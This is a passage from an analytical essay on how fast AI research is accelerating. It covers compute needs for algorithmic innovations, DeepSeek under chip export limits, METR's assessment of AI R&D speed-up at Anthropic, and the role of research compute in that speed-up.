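| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 149 | 4.8 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,540 | 22 hours |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 | needs about 50 H100s |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s gives about the same result, although it excludes different methods. ZeRO, for example, fits within the GPT-2 cap but needs more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them, though those steps may have to run on many chips.

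Developing the transformer took very little compute, well under both caps, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to this architecture with most of the software gain since 2012. Its full value appeared only in training runs many thousands of times larger than those used to develop it.

Newer methods used more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, total compute rose 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware they ran on rose 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more and not just benefiting from cheaper chips. The half that fits under the caps therefore probably consists mostly of older methods, and a cap that looked mild in 2018 would exclude more new work every year.

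If the trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A company with a million H100s would have a thousand times the hardware needed for one such project. If its supply of chips then stopped growing while the hardware needed per project kept growing 2.1-fold a year, that margin would last about nine years. It would run out sooner if the company wanted to test many ideas at once, and might last longer if researchers have been using more compute mainly because more was available, which Barnett thinks explains at least part of the increase.

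Barnett's totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. If 20 ideas of similar size failed for every one that worked, the transformer would have taken 21 times as much compute, which is still only about 29 hours on eight H100s. Later tests of whether a method works in large models are a bigger omission, since they can take far more compute than the original research and often appear in other papers or in none. Barnett also left out post-training and everything that companies keep secret. He counted methods without weighting them by their effect, so "half of the innovations" could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

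The catalogue is good evidence that people can find important ideas with few chips, but much weaker evidence that they could have recognised which ideas would matter at large scale without testing them at that scale.

### Chinese developers with restricted chips

Barnett infers that US limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because the chips those countries already have are enough for most experiments. China's developers are the closest thing to a test of this, and the two models in his catalogue allow a rough comparison.

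Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most tasks with less than a tenth of the training compute.

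Part of that gap comes from Meta's choice to make Llama 3 a dense network, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that was already well known. DeepSeek itself developed only five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for V3, and he warns that even this share is probably inflated, because developers tend to cite their own research.

The restriction was also milder than it sounds. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 does arithmetic at the same speed for this kind of work but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slow links. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries or train on the output of American models, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in early 2025. If it did, its model relied partly on American companies' compute.

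DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought chips were still necessary despite better algorithms. In a 2024 interview, he said the company's problem was the export ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek was also catching up with other companies, so its progress is weak evidence of how fast a whole field would advance if everyone's hardware stopped growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

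The most direct evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, describes how METR reached this figure. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress by scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

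Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that companies' unreleased models rule out a single jump in progress with no other change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern, with the jump coming when Claude Mythos appeared. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times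 this year.

Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

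#### Software or compute

METR's staff are confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If so, it came from software in the broad sense, including better data and post-training. Bot Mutiny lists METR's estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted material, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't see how fast the software improved. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster.

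Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the acceleration in software from the public figure. If training compute kept its old pace, software must have sped up by more than effective compute did. Suppose training compute and software efficiency had each been growing fourfold a year, so that effective compute grew 16-fold. Twice that pace is 256-fold a year (16 × 16). If training compute still grows fourfold, software efficiency must grow 64-fold, which is three times its old pace because 64 is 4 × 4 × 4. Under assumptions she considers reasonable, Cotra estimates that software sped up by 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

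She then estimates how much more labour this acceleration would require. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find and Anthropic has kept up the faster pace for months, she guesses that AI currently has the same effect as making every researcher about ten times as fast.

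METR's staff estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but call that judgement very uncertain. They think other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Their reasons for the 80% estimate are also redacted. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

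The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up AI research by a large factor at a real company. I give its central figure of 2 a lot of weight because outsiders can check part of it, and the 80% much less because they can't check it at all.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so a factor of eight "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

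Even if every line were as useful as before, eight times the code would not mean eight times the research, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and talk to each other. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code, and AI speeds up only that half. The production function from the debate about labour and compute can then combine coding with the other work. The elasticity here describes how easily extra code makes up for a lack of everything else.

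| Elasticity | Speed-up of each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The answer in the last column hardly changes with the elasticity, which is surprising because the elasticity matters so much elsewhere. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so the observed eightfold increase in code would require an enormous speed-up. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel. The eightfold increase also rules out the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because code output could then have at most doubled.

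The calculation holds only if a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024. AI systems tend to write longer programs for the same job, and people use them to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it adds little, the real increase in output is about 2.7-fold and research speeds up only 1.6 times. Engineers may also write more code because it has become more enjoyable, or because managers can see how much they write.

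Researchers who work faster still have to share the company's chips, so software progress speeds up less than their work does. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>. With no extra compute, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up software progress 1.8 times, and a 1.6-fold gain speeds it up 1.3 times. Both are below the twofold to threefold acceleration that Cotra infers from METR's assessment. The difference could come from AI's help with work other than coding, improvements after June, or more chips for experiments.

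### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. By November, according to Cotra, informal reports from staff had reached about 12 times. That is close to her own estimate of ten times, but the agreement means little because her estimate depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. With Greenblatt's exponents, speeding up software progress two to three times takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour, not counting the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

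People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial (METR, 2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them faster. Nobody should expect the same slowdown with the models of late 2026, since the trial used tools from early 2025, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is a more lasting finding. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

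Respondents to these surveys answered questions about work they were actually doing, whereas the eight AI researchers whose guesses Davidson cites answered a harder, hypothetical question. Experts also disagreed about how much AI could speed up research at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could accelerate progress dramatically.

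Two of Anthropic's other measurements don't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. The first concerns judgement, which may matter most on fixed hardware, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more compute. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the staff's, because they deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

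In the second, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If that is typical, AI agents could produce many successes in small experiments, but the number of large experiments would still determine how many of those successes proved useful.

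### How much of the acceleration came from more experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to give its researchers more compute for these, because each additional chip becomes more valuable once AI helps researchers come up with ideas and code faster. In his simplest case, a company that wanted the most progress for its money would increase research compute by the same factor as AI increased labour.

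Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, uses Greenblatt's exponents to attribute 55% of the combined increase to AI's help and 45% to additional compute. Applied to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, this split would assign 44 percentage points to AI's help and 36 to the additional compute, leaving the other 20% unexplained.

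Tadepalli had no figures for Anthropic's research compute, so the argument rests on what a sensible company would have done. Some of what the staff told METR fits it. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The NanoGPT entrant quoted earlier, whose trials were far smaller, had named only ideas as the bottleneck.

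His calculation also assumes that a company can keep adding compute at the same cost. In practice, chips for experiments must come from new purchases or from training and serving users, and each further chip is harder to spare. If the cost rose quickly as Anthropic added compute, the company would have added less of it, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. He finds it hard to believe that Anthropic was simply slow to react, since dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions such a company makes.

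He also cites estimates from Epoch AI that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that compute should have at least as much weight as labour. Crediting AI with the full 80% would require a weight of about 90% for labour, far above its share of this spending.

Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

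In its assessment, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That forecast covers compute for experiments, but it is about a company that can buy more, so it does not directly address fixed hardware. Tadepalli thinks the forecast is true because the company can buy more compute. Money is not running short either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

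Greenblatt's formula roughly estimates what the same AI assistance would have achieved with less hardware. Suppose software progress at Anthropic became 2.5 times as fast because AI assistance and research compute both rose 2.5-fold above their previous trends. If compute had stayed on its previous trend, the acceleration would have been about 1.7-fold. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year, Greenblatt's estimate for hardware, and then stopped growing, research after one year would be 1.9 times slower than if the growth had continued. A single year without new chips would therefore more than cancel the 1.7-fold gain, unless AI's contribution to research kept rising, as it did over the past year.
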